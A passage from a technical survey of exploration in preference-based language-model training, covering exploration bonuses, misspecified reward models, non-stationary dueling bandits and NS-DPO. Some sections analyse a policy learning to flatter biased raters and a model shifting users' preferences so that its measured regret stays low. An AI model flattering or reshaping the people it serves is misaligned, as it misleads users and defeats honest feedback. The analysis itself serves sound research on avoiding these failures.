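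What Wu and colleagues call greedy sampling computes the policy greedily but does not pick the opponent greedily, which gives it a form of exploration that the fully on-policy loop lacks. The drawback is that the policy wins by a landslide once it is much better than the reference.

The theorems are consistent with each other. In Xie and colleagues' counterexample with $\beta=0.01$, total regret reaches at least 16,800 by round 134,000, while $\log T$ is about 12. A bound of a constant times $\log T$ can still hold for such a loop, but only if the constant is at least 1,400. Any such constant must grow exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks, as the constants in the proven bounds do. Logarithmic regret describes long-run behavior, and a training run with a few large batches may end long before that.

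If the reference policy writes a good response only once in a million times, even a large first batch will probably miss it. A bonus could help if it can direct the policy towards good responses and not merely away from common ones. When there are only two possible responses, steering away from the common one leads to the good one, but this doesn't work for text because almost everything a model rarely writes is bad.

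### A bonus and a steering correction, side by side

An exploration bonus and the steering correction both change the myopic objective to account for later reward models, but this does not by itself make one a substitute for the other. None of these papers compares the two directly, so we derive a comparison ourselves below, for a case simple enough to write both down.

Let the reward be linear, $r=\theta^\top\psi(y)$, and suppose that raters score single responses, so that the learner can fit $\theta$ by least squares without regularisation. The Hessian is then $H=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[\psi\psi^\top]$. Write $\bar\psi$ for the average features of what the policy writes. The gradient of the reward with respect to $\theta$ is just $\psi$, so Gauthier and colleagues' general formula for the steering term reduces to

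$$\text{steering}(y)=\big(s(y)-r(y)\big)\;\bar\psi^\top H^{-1}\psi(y).$$

For the bonus, let $V$ be the sum of $\psi\psi^\top$ over the $n$ responses that raters have scored. If they came from the current policy, $V\approx nH$, and an elliptical bonus of width 1 is

$$\text{bonus}(y)=\sqrt{\psi(y)^\top V^{-1}\psi(y)}\;\approx\;\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\psi(y)^\top H^{-1}\psi(y)}.$$

Both formulas contain $H^{-1}$, which gives more weight to features that vary little in the data. The rest is different. Suppose that

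$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \bar\psi=(0.8,\;0.1),\qquad \psi(y)=(0.5,\;1).$$

The response $y$ has much more of the second feature than the policy's usual output. Then

$$\bar\psi^\top H^{-1}\psi=0.8\times0.5+\frac{0.1\times1}{0.1}=1.4,\qquad \psi^\top H^{-1}\psi=0.5^2+\frac{1^2}{0.1}=10.25.$$

| Error in the reward of $y$ | Labels, $n$ | Steering term | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
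| Underrated by 0.5 | 100 | $+0.70$ | 0.32 |
| Overrated by 0.5 | 100 | $-0.70$ | 0.32 |
| None | 100 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Underrated by 0.5 | 10,000 | $+0.70$ | 0.03 |
| Overrated by 0.5 | 10,000 | $-0.70$ | 0.03 |

The bonus is always positive and depends on which features raters have already tested, not on how they judged them, so it encourages the policy to write $y$ even if the learner has overrated $y$. The steering term discourages an overrated response immediately, but only because the formula already contains the true judgement $s$.

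The two corrections also address different sources of error. With a finite number of labels, noise makes the fitted $\theta$ differ from the best possible one. The bonus measures how large this difference could plausibly be, and it shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. The steering term depends on the errors that remain in the best possible fit. If some $\theta$ reproduces $s$ exactly, there are no such errors and the steering term is zero for every response. Otherwise, the errors and the steering term remain even with unlimited labels.

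A bonus therefore does not approximate the steering term. With a well-specified model and few labels, exploring can help a lot and steering cannot help at all. The reverse is true with a badly specified model and plentiful labels.

The steering term can also have the opposite sign from the error. If $\psi(y)=(0.5,-1)$ instead, the bonus is still 0.32, but $\bar\psi^\top H^{-1}\psi$ is now $-0.6$, so a response underrated by 0.5 gets a steering term of $-0.30$. To raise this response's reward, retraining would have to lower the weight on the second feature, which would reduce the learned reward of the policy's typical output. The exact correction penalizes this reduction, even though the response should have a higher reward. A bonus cannot create this particular incentive to suppress good evidence, because it doesn't depend on how the labels will turn out.

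### When the reward model is too simple

Suppose answers are brief, medium or long, with lengths $-1$, 0 and 1. Raters score medium answers at 1 and the others at 0. The reward model is a constant plus a weight times length, so it can fit a preference for longer or shorter answers, but not one for medium answers over both.

With equal numbers of each answer, the best fit gives all three a reward of $1/3$. More labels only make the learner more certain of these values. For an elliptical bonus after 100 labels, the figures are:

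| Answer | True judgement | Fitted reward | Bonus | Fitted reward plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Medium | 1 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Long | 0 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The bonus is larger for brief and long answers than for medium ones, which are the best, because the extremes are more informative about the weight on length. If the policy follows the bonus and writes only brief and long answers, in equal numbers, the learner estimates that both are worth 0. It therefore estimates that medium answers are worth 0 too, and they still have the smallest bonus. The data already included scores for medium answers, but the model has no parameter that can represent their advantage.

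The exact steering term would fix the ranking. When the model includes a constant, $\bar\psi^\top H^{-1}\psi$ equals 1 for every response, so the fitted reward plus the steering term equals $s$. But this again assumes that the learner knows $s$. Adding the square of the length as a third feature is simpler, because the model can then fit all three answers from ordinary labels alone. This agrees with the ablation in which a wider reward network largely removed alignment collapse.

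Real failures can combine a poor model with missing coverage, as in a linear simulation by Gauthier and colleagues. Each response is a list of 50 numbers. Only the first three are meant to capture what raters value, and the true score peaks at 10 when each of them equals 2. The reward model starts with roughly the right weights on these three and small random weights on the other 47. In each of 300 iterations, the policy takes one gradient step and the reward model trains on the single response that results. The standard policy drifts in the 47 irrelevant directions, and its true score falls while its learned reward stays high. With the relaxed correction, which uses the true score, the policy gets close to the peak.

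Part of this failure comes from poor coverage. The initial random weights typically leave the reward's direction about 22 degrees off, and training on one response at a time does little to correct it, as in the earlier linear example. A bonus or more varied responses should expose this error, although Gauthier and colleagues tested neither in this simulation.

The rest comes from the linear reward model. Even if exploration corrected the direction completely, a linear reward would keep increasing along it, so only the penalty of $\tfrac{0.2}{2}\|y\|^2$ would stop the policy from going further. If the policy moves to its optimum each round and we ignore the small weight decay, it settles where the learned reward and the true score agree. We calculate that this point is well past the peak, with a score of about 5 out of 10.

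A bonus can sometimes help indirectly when the model is poor. If the new comparisons clearly don't fit the model, a developer may notice and add the missing feature. The benefit then comes from changing the model, and the bonus alone would not have produced it.

### When the feedback is biased

The remaining case is biased feedback, as in the business plan example. Raters score the flattering answer, A, higher than the honest answer, B, by 0.5, although B is better by 1 in the long run. After $n$ comparisons, the standard error of A's observed win rate is $\sqrt{0.62\times0.38/n}$.

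| Comparisons | Expected win rate of A | Standard errors above 50% | 95% interval for the reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | 2.5 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 62% | 8.0 | 0.37 to 0.63 |

The interval shrinks around the wrong value. The long-run gap is $-1$, which even the wider interval excludes. An exploration bonus uses the width of such an interval to estimate where more data would be useful. As the interval narrows, the bonus fades, and the learner stops exploring while highly confident in A.

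Exploration can even make the outcome worse. Suppose that without training, the reference policy writes A, the flattering response, only 2% of the time. Under a passive loop, A may lose its first few comparisons by chance and nearly disappear, which in this case is better for users. A good exploration method samples A enough to test it fairly. The optimal policy for $s$ then writes A 20% of the time with $\beta=0.2$, and 75% of the time with $\beta=0.1$.

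Steering does not prevent this error, since it moves the effective reward towards $s$ and vanishes when $r=s$. The regret theorems do not rule it out either, because they define the best policy by the same judgements that generate the labels. Once the learner ranks A first, its temperature-zero regret is zero under $s$, but under $U$ it falls short by 1 in every round, so the total shortfall grows in proportion to $T$.

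Exploration might still help by finding a third response, such as an honest answer with a kinder tone, that raters prefer to A and that also serves people well. If the best-rated answers are usually good ones, searching more widely for them is worthwhile despite some bias. But the same search may find a response that flatters more skilfully, and raters' immediate judgements cannot distinguish the two. The value of a bonus therefore depends on the quality of the labels that guide the search.

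### Finding out which error is present

These errors call for different remedies, and a developer can often tell them apart with a modest number of extra labels.

One way to check for missing coverage is to force comparisons that the policy would rarely produce. In the example of C, 50 comparisons with A or B would be enough. C should win 73% of them, which is about 3.7 standard errors above half, and the reward model's low estimate of C would change quickly. Candidates like C are hard to find in practice, though sampling from the reference policy or a different model might produce them.

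One way to check whether the reward model is too simple is to compare its predictions with raters' choices on pairs that already have plenty of labels. In the example of medium answers, if medium answers score 1 higher than long ones in $s$, raters prefer them 73% of the time, but a model that uses only length and is trained on a balanced mixture predicts 50%. After 100 comparisons, this discrepancy is about five standard errors. If it persists after the model is retrained on the same pairs, a shortage of data does not explain it.

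Neither check detects biased feedback. The reward model predicts that A will win 62% of the time, and A does win 62% of the time. The bias shows up only when the predictions are compared with a different kind of label, such as the same people's judgements after they have seen the consequences.

| Error | Does a bonus help? | What addresses the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage: raters have rarely compared the response | Yes, if the bonus reaches it | Comparisons that include the response |
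| Reward model too simple: no setting of its parameters fits $s$ | Perhaps not, and it can point the wrong way | A richer model, or a correction for known errors |
| Biased feedback: $s$ ranks responses differently from $U$ | Not by itself, and it can speed up the harm | Labels that carry information about $U$ |

When several errors occur together, it is safer to collect at least a small sample of delayed judgements before making the reward model more expressive or the bonus stronger. A more expressive model fits biased judgements more closely, and a stronger bonus leads the policy sooner to responses that exploit the bias.

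## How should exploration change when preferences drift?

An exploration bonus that shrinks as comparisons accumulate relies on old comparisons staying accurate. When preferences drift, a learner can assign high confidence to a preference that has since changed, and the shrinking bonus does not prompt it to collect new comparisons.

Suppose raters prefer response A to response B by 1, and an initial batch compares the two 25 times. For simplicity, assume each comparison is a noisy reading of the reward gap. With an elliptical bonus of width 3, B's bonus is $3/\sqrt{25}=0.6$. Its optimistic score relative to A is $-1+0.6=-0.4$, so the learner picks A and never compares B again. If raters later prefer B by 1, the learner still scores B at $-0.4$.

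In many theoretical algorithms the bonus grows roughly like $\sqrt{\log t}$, so the learner eventually tries B again. But if the bonus is 0.6 in round 100, it reaches 1.0, the level needed to try B, only around round 360,000.

Drift therefore creates a second reason to explore. Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, point out that the learner must also spend comparisons on checking that its earlier observations still hold. They distinguish *passively adaptive* algorithms, which give old observations less weight, from *actively adaptive* ones, which try to detect a change and then discard what came before it. (This use of "passive" is unrelated to passive exploration.)

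### Dueling bandits with moving preferences

Most of the relevant theory concerns *dueling bandits*. In each round, the learner picks two of $K$ options and observes which one wins. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, let the win probabilities $P_t$ change from round to round. If $i^*_t$ is the best option in round $t$, comparing $k$ with $k'$ costs

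$$\tfrac12\big[P_t(i^*_t\succ k)+P_t(i^*_t\succ k')-1\big].$$

This regret is zero only when the learner compares the best option with itself. If the best option beats a rival 73% of the time, each comparison between them adds 0.115 to the regret. Kolpaczki and colleagues also study *weak regret*, which counts only the better option of the pair. This suits a service whose users see two responses and keep the one they like. The learner can then test other options against its current favourite without adding to weak regret, as long as the favourite is the best option.

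How much regret is unavoidable depends on how much preferences move. Saha and Gupta use two measures. One is the number $S$ of stretches during which preferences stay constant. The other is the *total variation*, which adds up the largest change in any win probability from each round to the next:

$$V_T=\sum_{t=2}^{T}\max_{a,b}\big|P_t(a\succ b)-P_{t-1}(a\succ b)\big|.$$

Up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm has dynamic regret of order

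$$\sqrt{SKT}\qquad\text{or}\qquad V_T^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3},$$

depending on which measure it uses. They also prove lower bounds of the same order, so no algorithm can improve on these rates in the worst case. In the hard cases, a randomly chosen option is slightly better than all the others during each stretch. Earlier stretches give no clue to the next winner, so the learner has to start its search again.

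The cube root comes from a trade-off between relearning and relying on stale results, which recurs throughout this subject. Suppose the learner divides the $T$ rounds into blocks of length $D$ and starts afresh in each. Learning adds regret of about $\sqrt{KD}$ per block, or $T\sqrt{K/D}$ in total, and drift within the blocks adds about $D\,V_T$. Shorter blocks reduce the regret from drift but increase the regret from learning. The two amounts are equal at $D=K^{1/3}(T/V_T)^{2/3}$, where each equals the second rate above.

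With 10 options and 100,000 rounds, $\sqrt{SKT}$ is 1,000 for constant preferences and 5,000 for 25 stretches. These figures omit large constants and logarithms, so only their ratio means much. If preferences drift gradually, with some win rate moving by $v$ in every round, then $V_T\approx vT$ and the average regret per round is about $(Kv)^{1/3}$. This does not depend on $T$, so longer training does not reduce it. For $v=0.0005$ and $K=10$, the average regret is about 0.17 per round.

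The algorithm runs two copies of a standard bandit method against each other and rewards each copy when its option wins. After every round, it also gives each option a small share of the total weight, so that no option's weight falls too far for it to come back after preferences change. Without this share, an option that had lost for 10,000 rounds might need a very long winning run to recover.

If preferences are cyclic, there may be no option that beats all the others. For this case, Saha and Gupta score each option by its win rate against a random opponent, called its *Borda score*, but their guarantee weakens to a rate that includes a $T^{5/6}$ term. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) improves on this result, which it describes as suboptimal and dependent on knowing in advance how much preferences change.

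### When the amount of change is unknown

Saha and Gupta's main rates have the same practical weakness, because the learner must know $S$ or $V_T$ before it starts. If it doesn't know $S$, their guarantee grows to $S\sqrt{KT}$, which is 25,000 instead of 5,000 in the example with 25 stretches.

Kleine Buening and Saha (2022), in *ANACONDA*, remove this requirement and count only changes in the best option. ANACONDA's regret is of order $K\sqrt{(S_{\text{best}}+1)T}$, up to logarithms, where $S_{\text{best}}$ is the number of those changes. In one of their examples, option 1 beats options 2 and 3 with probability 55% in every round, while the preference between 2 and 3 reverses each round. The preferences change $T-1$ times, but $S_{\text{best}} = 0$ because option 1 is always the best.

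The algorithm keeps a set of good options and eliminates those that have lost too much. It also schedules random *replays*, temporary periods in which every option is available again. A replay planned to last $m$ rounds begins with probability $1/\sqrt{mk}$, where $k$ is the number of rounds since the last full restart. For $m=64$, this is 1 in 80 after 100 rounds and 1 in 800 after 10,000. The algorithm checks less often as evidence of stability accumulates, but never stops checking. If it eventually eliminates every option from the good set through these replays, the best option has almost certainly changed, and the algorithm restarts.

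Kolpaczki and colleagues detect changes more directly. They use a fixed fraction of rounds to compare all pairs in turn, and reset the learner when a pair's win rate differs enough between the first and second halves of a window. This needs one window per pair, or 45 windows for 10 options and 499,500 for 1,000. Neither method could cover all the responses a language model might write, but either could monitor a short list of candidates or a few broad styles.

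A learner may be able to ignore even more of the changes. If the best option changes only briefly and slightly, staying with the old one adds almost no regret. Kleine Buening and Saha call a shift *significant* only when every option has built up regret of at least $\sqrt{K\times\text{length}}$ over some stretch since the last significant shift.

*When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) shows that a learner cannot always exploit this. In one example, a hidden fair coin toss before each round determines the preferences among three options. On heads, option 1 always beats option 3, while option 2 narrowly loses to option 1 and narrowly beats option 3. On tails, all of these preferences reverse. Option 2 is safe because it never loses by more than a tiny margin. But averaged over the coin tosses, each option beats each of the others half the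 time, so the learner cannot identify option 2 from the results. The paper proves that every algorithm has regret of at least $T/8$ in some environment of this kind, even though no significant shift occurs.

A pool that mixed two opposed groups of raters at random would produce the same uninformative data, so the problem isn't purely artificial. But it depends on an odd pattern of preferences, in which option 1 always beats option 3 although each is nearly level with option 2. The *stochastic triangle inequality* excludes this pattern. It requires that, for any three ranked options, the first's margin over the third is at most the sum of the first's margin over the second and the second's margin over the third. Under this inequality and strong transitivity, Suk and Agarwal attain regret of order $\sqrt{K(\tilde L+1)T}$ for $\tilde L$ significant shifts, without knowing $\tilde L$. Bradley-Terry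 preferences meet both conditions.

### Forgetting old comparisons with NS-DPO

For language models, the best-developed method is passively adaptive. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, introduce non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which lets the judgement in the Bradley-Terry model depend on time:

$$P_t(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(s_t(x,y)-s_t(x,y')\big).$$

The aim is a policy for the present, round $T$. A comparison from round $t_i$ may no longer match $s_T$, so NS-DPO multiplies its term in the DPO loss by a power of the discount $\gamma$:

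$$\mathcal L_{\text{NS}}(\pi)=-\sum_i\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+\mid x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^-\mid x_i)}\right).$$

At $\gamma=0.95$, a comparison from 20 rounds ago counts 36% as much as a new one, and one from 50 rounds ago counts 8% as much. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary DPO loss.

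The theory covers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ features, up to normalisation. Let $B_T$ bound the total distance that the best policy's parameters move during data collection. With $1-\gamma=\sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, the final policy's shortfall in current reward is at most of order

$$d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}$$

for $n$ comparisons, up to logarithms. For a fixed $B_T$, halving this bound takes 16 times as much data, against 4 times at the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate for constant rewards. If preferences keep drifting at a steady speed, $B_T$ grows along with the data and the guarantee never approaches zero. The theorem also assumes that the developer knows $B_T$, that every round has comparisons, and that the reference policy covers every direction in feature space.

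Son and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B-chat with three kinds of simulated drift over 100 time steps. They measured *reward accuracy*, the share of held-out pairs from the present in which the policy's implied reward is higher for the preferred response.

| Dataset | Simulated drift | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA, survey questions on world issues | Gradual, from US opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil | NS-DPO above 60%, DPO around 55% |
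| UltraFeedback, general chat prompts | Sudden, from one reward model's labels to another's at step 51, 66 or 81 | NS-DPO above 50% throughout, and up to 20 points ahead |
| Helpful and Harmless, prompts that test safety | Gradual, from a helpfulness score to a safety score | NS-DPO over 10 points ahead of DPO |

Including the time step in the prompt, which might have let plain DPO learn the trend, did not help much. NS-DPO matched DPO on UltraFeedback data without drift, and also when switching reward models reversed at most about 70% of the labels.

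Discounting helps after a sudden change because it gives more weight to recent comparisons. When preferences switch at step 81, only 20% of the comparisons reflect current preferences, but discounting with $\gamma=0.95$ gives them about 65% of the weight. Plain DPO weights all comparisons equally, so if the switch reverses every label, it learns mainly from labels that are now wrong.

These results are convincing about fitting a dataset whose labels have changed, but less so about training a good assistant, because reward accuracy measures how well the policy ranks existing responses, not how well it writes new ones. For sudden changes in the Helpful and Harmless data, Son and colleagues also computed $\gamma$ from the true change point, which a developer would not normally know. The exact value may not matter much, since any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97 gave more than 80% accuracy in a small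 synthetic test.

All the drift was also artificial, although instability in real people causes similar problems. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that preference models made significantly more errors about participants whose judgements were unstable over time.

Discounting also weights comparisons by age alone. A developer may want to follow changing tastes in style while keeping an old rule against dangerous advice. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, describes this as arbitration between values rather than simple forgetting. It cites two methods, CPPO and COPR, that weight data to retain earlier preferences while learning new ones.

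The main limitation of NS-DPO for exploration, though, is that it learns from a fixed dataset, so it reweights existing comparisons but does not choose which new ones to collect. Son and colleagues say the method could extend to the online setting but leave this to future work.

### How fast should a learner forget?

Lowering $\gamma$ makes the learner rely less on stale data, but it also makes its estimates noisier. For example, suppose a win rate is near 50% and rises by 0.0005 every round. The learner compares the pair once per round and estimates the current win rate with a discounted average of the outcomes.

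The weighted average age of the data is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ rounds, so the estimate lags by 0.0005 times that number. The estimate is as noisy as one from $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$ equally weighted comparisons, so its standard error is 0.5 divided by the square root of that count.

| $\gamma$ | Average age | Lag bias | Standard error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 19 rounds | 0.01 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
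| 0.99 | 99 rounds | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.061 |
| 0.999 | 999 rounds | 0.50 | 0.011 | 0.50 |

(The combined error is the root mean square. The last row is a long-run limit that a win rate could hardly reach, because at this speed it would go from 0 to 1 in 2,000 rounds. If collection and drift had begun together 1,000 rounds ago, the lag would be about 0.21.)

The learner with $\gamma=0.999$ has by far the smallest standard error, but its estimates are by far the least accurate. A bonus computed from that standard error would lead it to stop exploring.

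For drift of $v$ per round and $m$ comparisons of the pair per round, the squared error is approximately

$$\frac{v^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{1-\gamma}{8m},\qquad\text{with its minimum at}\qquad 1-\gamma=(16\,m\,v^2)^{1/3}.$$

In the example, the best discount is about 0.984, with an error of 0.054. If preferences drifted eight times as fast, the learner should forget four times as fast, and the error would only double. The error thus grows as the cube root of the drift speed, as in Saha and Gupta's rate for total variation.

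The formula also shows why forgetting cannot replace exploration. If the policy rarely writes one of the two responses, so that the pair comes up in only 4% of rounds, the best discount rises to about 0.995 and the error to 0.16. A shorter memory would leave too few comparisons, and a longer one would include too many old ones. Comparing the pair in every round would bring the error back down to 0.054, which changing $\gamma$ alone cannot do. With 50 comparisons per round, the error would fall to about 0.015, at a discount of 0.94. A single $\gamma$ for the whole dataset is therefore a compromise, because rare responses need a longer memory than common ones.

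### A bonus that grows back

Discounting can also decide which comparisons to collect. Apply $\gamma$ to the matrix that records past comparisons in the elliptical bonus:

$$V_t=\gamma V_{t-1}+\Delta_t\Delta_t^\top+(1-\gamma)\lambda I.$$

The last term keeps the ridge, the constant that makes $V_t$ invertible, at $\lambda$. If we ignore the ridge, a direction that no comparison has tested for $k$ rounds retains a fraction $\gamma^k$ of its recorded data. Its bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the remaining data, so the bonus grows by a factor of $\gamma^{-k/2}$, or about 1.65 for $\gamma=0.99$ and $k=100$.

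Response B's bonus grows from 0.6 to 1.0 in 102 rounds instead of 360,000, and the learner then compares B again. If raters have come to prefer B by 1, about ten new comparisons are enough to put it ahead. If they still prefer A by 1, the learner keeps testing B about once every 11 rounds. This testing never stops, because the bonus can never shrink to zero. Even a direction that the learner tests with a full unit of difference in every round keeps a bonus of at least $\sqrt{1-\gamma}=0.1$ times the width.

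Not every discounted algorithm behaves this way. Russac, Vernade and Cappé (2019), in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments*, propose D-LinUCB, a widely cited method for numerical rewards. Its bonus uses two matrices,

$$\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\tilde V\,V^{-1}\psi},$$

where $V$ discounts the data by $\gamma$ per round and $\tilde V$ by $\gamma^2$. In a direction that nobody tests, the two effects cancel, apart from the ridge. The bonus measures the noise in a weighted average, and shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves a weighted average unchanged.

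The difference is substantial. Take a direction with 99 fresh comparisons, each one unit apart, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=1$. For a width of 1, the bonuses are:

| Rounds without a test | No discount | One discounted matrix | Two matrices (D-LinUCB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

D-LinUCB does resume exploring, but only when the ridge term dominates the discounted data. Russac and colleagues account for drift separately, as a bias term in the regret analysis, and note that the current parameter may lie outside their confidence region. Son and colleagues' theory for NS-DPO uses a single discounted matrix, which matches the faster growth in the table, but they use the matrix to analyse a fixed dataset, not as an exploration bonus.

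A developer who wants the bonus to prompt new tests should therefore check which formula the code uses. The one-matrix version is a reasonable heuristic for the growing risk that an old result no longer holds, but $\gamma$ sets the assumed rate of growth, which may not match how fast preferences actually drift.

### When old information is not worth replacing

So far, drift has been a reason to explore more. It can also be a reason to explore less, because a learner that gives up immediate reward to discover a preference benefits only until that preference changes.

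Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, illustrate this with two coins that pay \$1 for heads. The first lands heads 99% of the time. The second always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability, but before each new toss there is a 99% chance that someone secretly replaces it with a new coin chosen the same way. Tossing the second coin reveals which side it always lands on, but that information is nearly always useless by the next round. The best strategy is to toss the first coin every time, which earns an average of 99 cents a round.

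Thompson sampling, which acts on a randomly drawn plausible reward, tosses the second coin at least 49.5% of the time, because in about half of its draws that coin always lands heads. It earns at most 75 cents a round. Versions that discount old data, use a sliding window or detect changes still sometimes toss the second coin. They improve the estimate of the current reward but do not account for how long new information will last.

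*Predictive sampling* takes into account how long information stays useful. In each round, it draws a plausible sequence of future rewards, estimates each option's current reward given that sequence, and picks the option with the highest estimate. If an option's value lasts, its future rewards are informative about its current one, so the estimate varies widely between draws and is sometimes the highest. For the second coin, even knowing that the next toss will be heads barely changes the estimate for the current toss. We calculate that this estimate never exceeds 51 cents, so predictive sampling never chooses the coin. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, predictive sampling beat Thompson sampling in every non-stationary environment they examined.

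This conflicts with the discounted bonus, which grows fastest where the learner forgets fastest. Suppose tastes in slang change monthly while the preference for correct code hardly changes. Giving slang its own, lower $\gamma$ would improve the estimate of current taste, but it would also raise the bonus for slang and direct more comparisons there, where answers go out of date soonest.

Whether a new test is worthwhile depends on how long its result will stay true. Suppose a proper test of B takes 15 comparisons, and each loses 1 unit of reward if B is still worse. There is a 10% chance that B is now better, in which case switching to it gains 1 unit per round until preferences change again. The expected loss from testing is 13.5 units and the expected gain is 0.1 units per round, so the test is worthwhile only if the new preference lasts more than 135 rounds.

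The best amount of exploration can rise and then fall as preferences drift faster. If preferences hardly move, old results are probably still right, so new tests are rarely necessary. With moderate drift, regular tests are worthwhile. If preferences change too fast for the learner to use the results, it should choose responses that are acceptable under most of the likely preferences. Predictive sampling adjusts exploration in this way automatically, but it needs a probabilistic model of how preferences change, which few developers have.

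### Drift that the model causes

Liu and colleagues assume that rewards change for outside reasons, whether or not the learner selects an option. Suk and Agarwal's impossibility result also uses changes that don't depend on the learner's choices. This assumption fits changes caused by an election or a new rater pool, but not the co-evolving preferences described earlier, where people come to like what the model writes.

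The difficulty lies in the measure as well as the proofs, because dynamic regret depends only on what raters like at the time. In the earlier example of long and short answers, the user ends up liking long ones, and a policy that then writes them has almost no dynamic regret. The measure leaves out what the user would have preferred if the policy had behaved differently, so a learner can achieve low regret by changing its raters' preferences.

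When the model causes the drift, $S$ and $V_T$ also depend on the learner. Exploring more aggressively might expose people to more unfamiliar responses and so change their preferences more, which would raise the quantity that the regret bound treats as given.

Discounting old comparisons is sensible when outside events have made them obsolete, but if the model has changed its users, those comparisons may be the only record of what they wanted beforehand. At $\gamma=0.99$, a comparison from 500 rounds ago has less than 1% of the weight of a new one. A developer could therefore keep an undiscounted archive and periodically ask people who have not used the model to compare the same pairs. If their preferences and those of regular users change together, the cause is probably outside the feedback loop. If only the users' preferences change, the model is a more likely cause, and it is no longer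 obvious that following the drift is right.

### No language-model study combines the two

Four searches of arXiv, covering papers from June 2025 onward, found no language-model study that combines preference drift with active exploration. The searches did not cover the wider web or work on routing queries between models, so such a study may exist. A January 2026 survey, *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, still treats bandit methods for non-stationary feedback as a possible future way to improve alignment.

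The closest methods handle either drift or the selection of comparisons, but not both. NS-DPO handles drift but does not select its comparisons. DEPO, from Zhang and colleagues, selects them using a bonus that depends on past data, but defines regret against a policy optimal for one fixed reward.

A useful first experiment would train a policy online against simulated raters who, partway through, change their minds about a response the policy has almost stopped writing. It would compare plain online DPO, discounting alone, and discounting with a bonus that grows back, at several speeds of drift. The calculations above predict that discounting alone will recover slowly, because there are so few new comparisons to give weight to, and that the bonus will stop being worthwhile once preferences change too quickly.

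## How can a learner gather informative comparisons without following noisy short-term preferences?

Fresh comparisons train the reward model on text the policy currently writes. Each update also changes the policy, often based on little evidence. Suppose response A has a 55% chance of beating response B in each comparison. In 20 comparisons, B wins the majority about 25% of the time, and they tie about 16% of the time. In 400 comparisons, B wins the majority about 2% of the time.

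What matters is the number of labels per distinction, not the size of the batch. A batch of 400 labels spread over 20 such pairs gets about five of them wrong. (A reward model pools evidence from similar pairs, which helps if the pairs really are similar.)

The policy update then magnifies the error. A 55% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.20, but after 20 labels the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.45. With $\beta=0.2$, an error of that size multiplies the policy's odds by 9.5, while the true gap would multiply them by only 2.7. After 400 labels, one standard error multiplies the odds by 1.65.

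Like extra labels, most of the methods below limit the damage from noise, not from bias.

### Letting one policy explore while another learns to serve

The policy that generates comparisons can differ from the one users interact with. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) train two policies. The *main agent* $\pi_t$ is the KL-regularised optimum for the current reward estimate. The *enhancer* generates the second response in each pair, and its only purpose is to make the comparison informative. Its responses can be poor without counting against the main agent.

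The enhancer looks for responses whose features differ from the main agent's in directions that past comparisons have rarely tested. Let $\bar\psi(\pi)$ be the average features of a policy's responses, and let $V$ be the matrix of past comparisons from the elliptical bonus. In simplified form, the enhancer maximises

$$\Gamma(\pi')=c\,\sqrt{\big(\bar\psi(\pi')-\bar\psi(\pi_t)\big)^\top V^{-1}\big(\bar\psi(\pi')-\bar\psi(\pi_t)\big)}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_t)\le\Gamma(\pi').$$

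The constraint lets the enhancer move away from the main agent only as far as the information is worth.

After two unlucky losses, the policy writes response C from the earlier example once in 7,300 responses. If the only feature is whether a response is C, then $V=1+2=3$. With width $c=1$, the enhancer may write C about once in 160 responses, so in batches of 50 pairs, C appears about every three rounds instead of every 73. With $c=3$, the enhancer may write C 94% of the time. The amount of exploration therefore depends heavily on the width, and nobody knows how to set it for a large network.

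The guarantee suits a few large batches. For $d$ features and an error of $\varepsilon$, the batch size is $d/(\kappa^2\varepsilon^2)$, where $\kappa$ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward allowed, and the number of rounds is roughly $d\log d$. With ten features, $\kappa=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that means about 25,000 comparisons in each of 36 rounds. The theorem guarantees only that the main agent is good in at least one round, so the algorithm finishes by choosing the best version on a validation set. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) extends the scheme to preferences that no reward function can describe. One version of its guarantee requires batch sizes proportional to the number of rounds.

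Practical enhancers are cruder, and none of the three methods below measures uncertainty. According to Xiong and colleagues, Anthropic paired Claude models from different points in training, and Meta also varied the sampling temperature for LLaMA 2. A learner can also draw $n$ responses from the main agent and keep the one with the highest reward, which holds the KL divergence from the main agent below $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, or about 1.2 for $n=8$.

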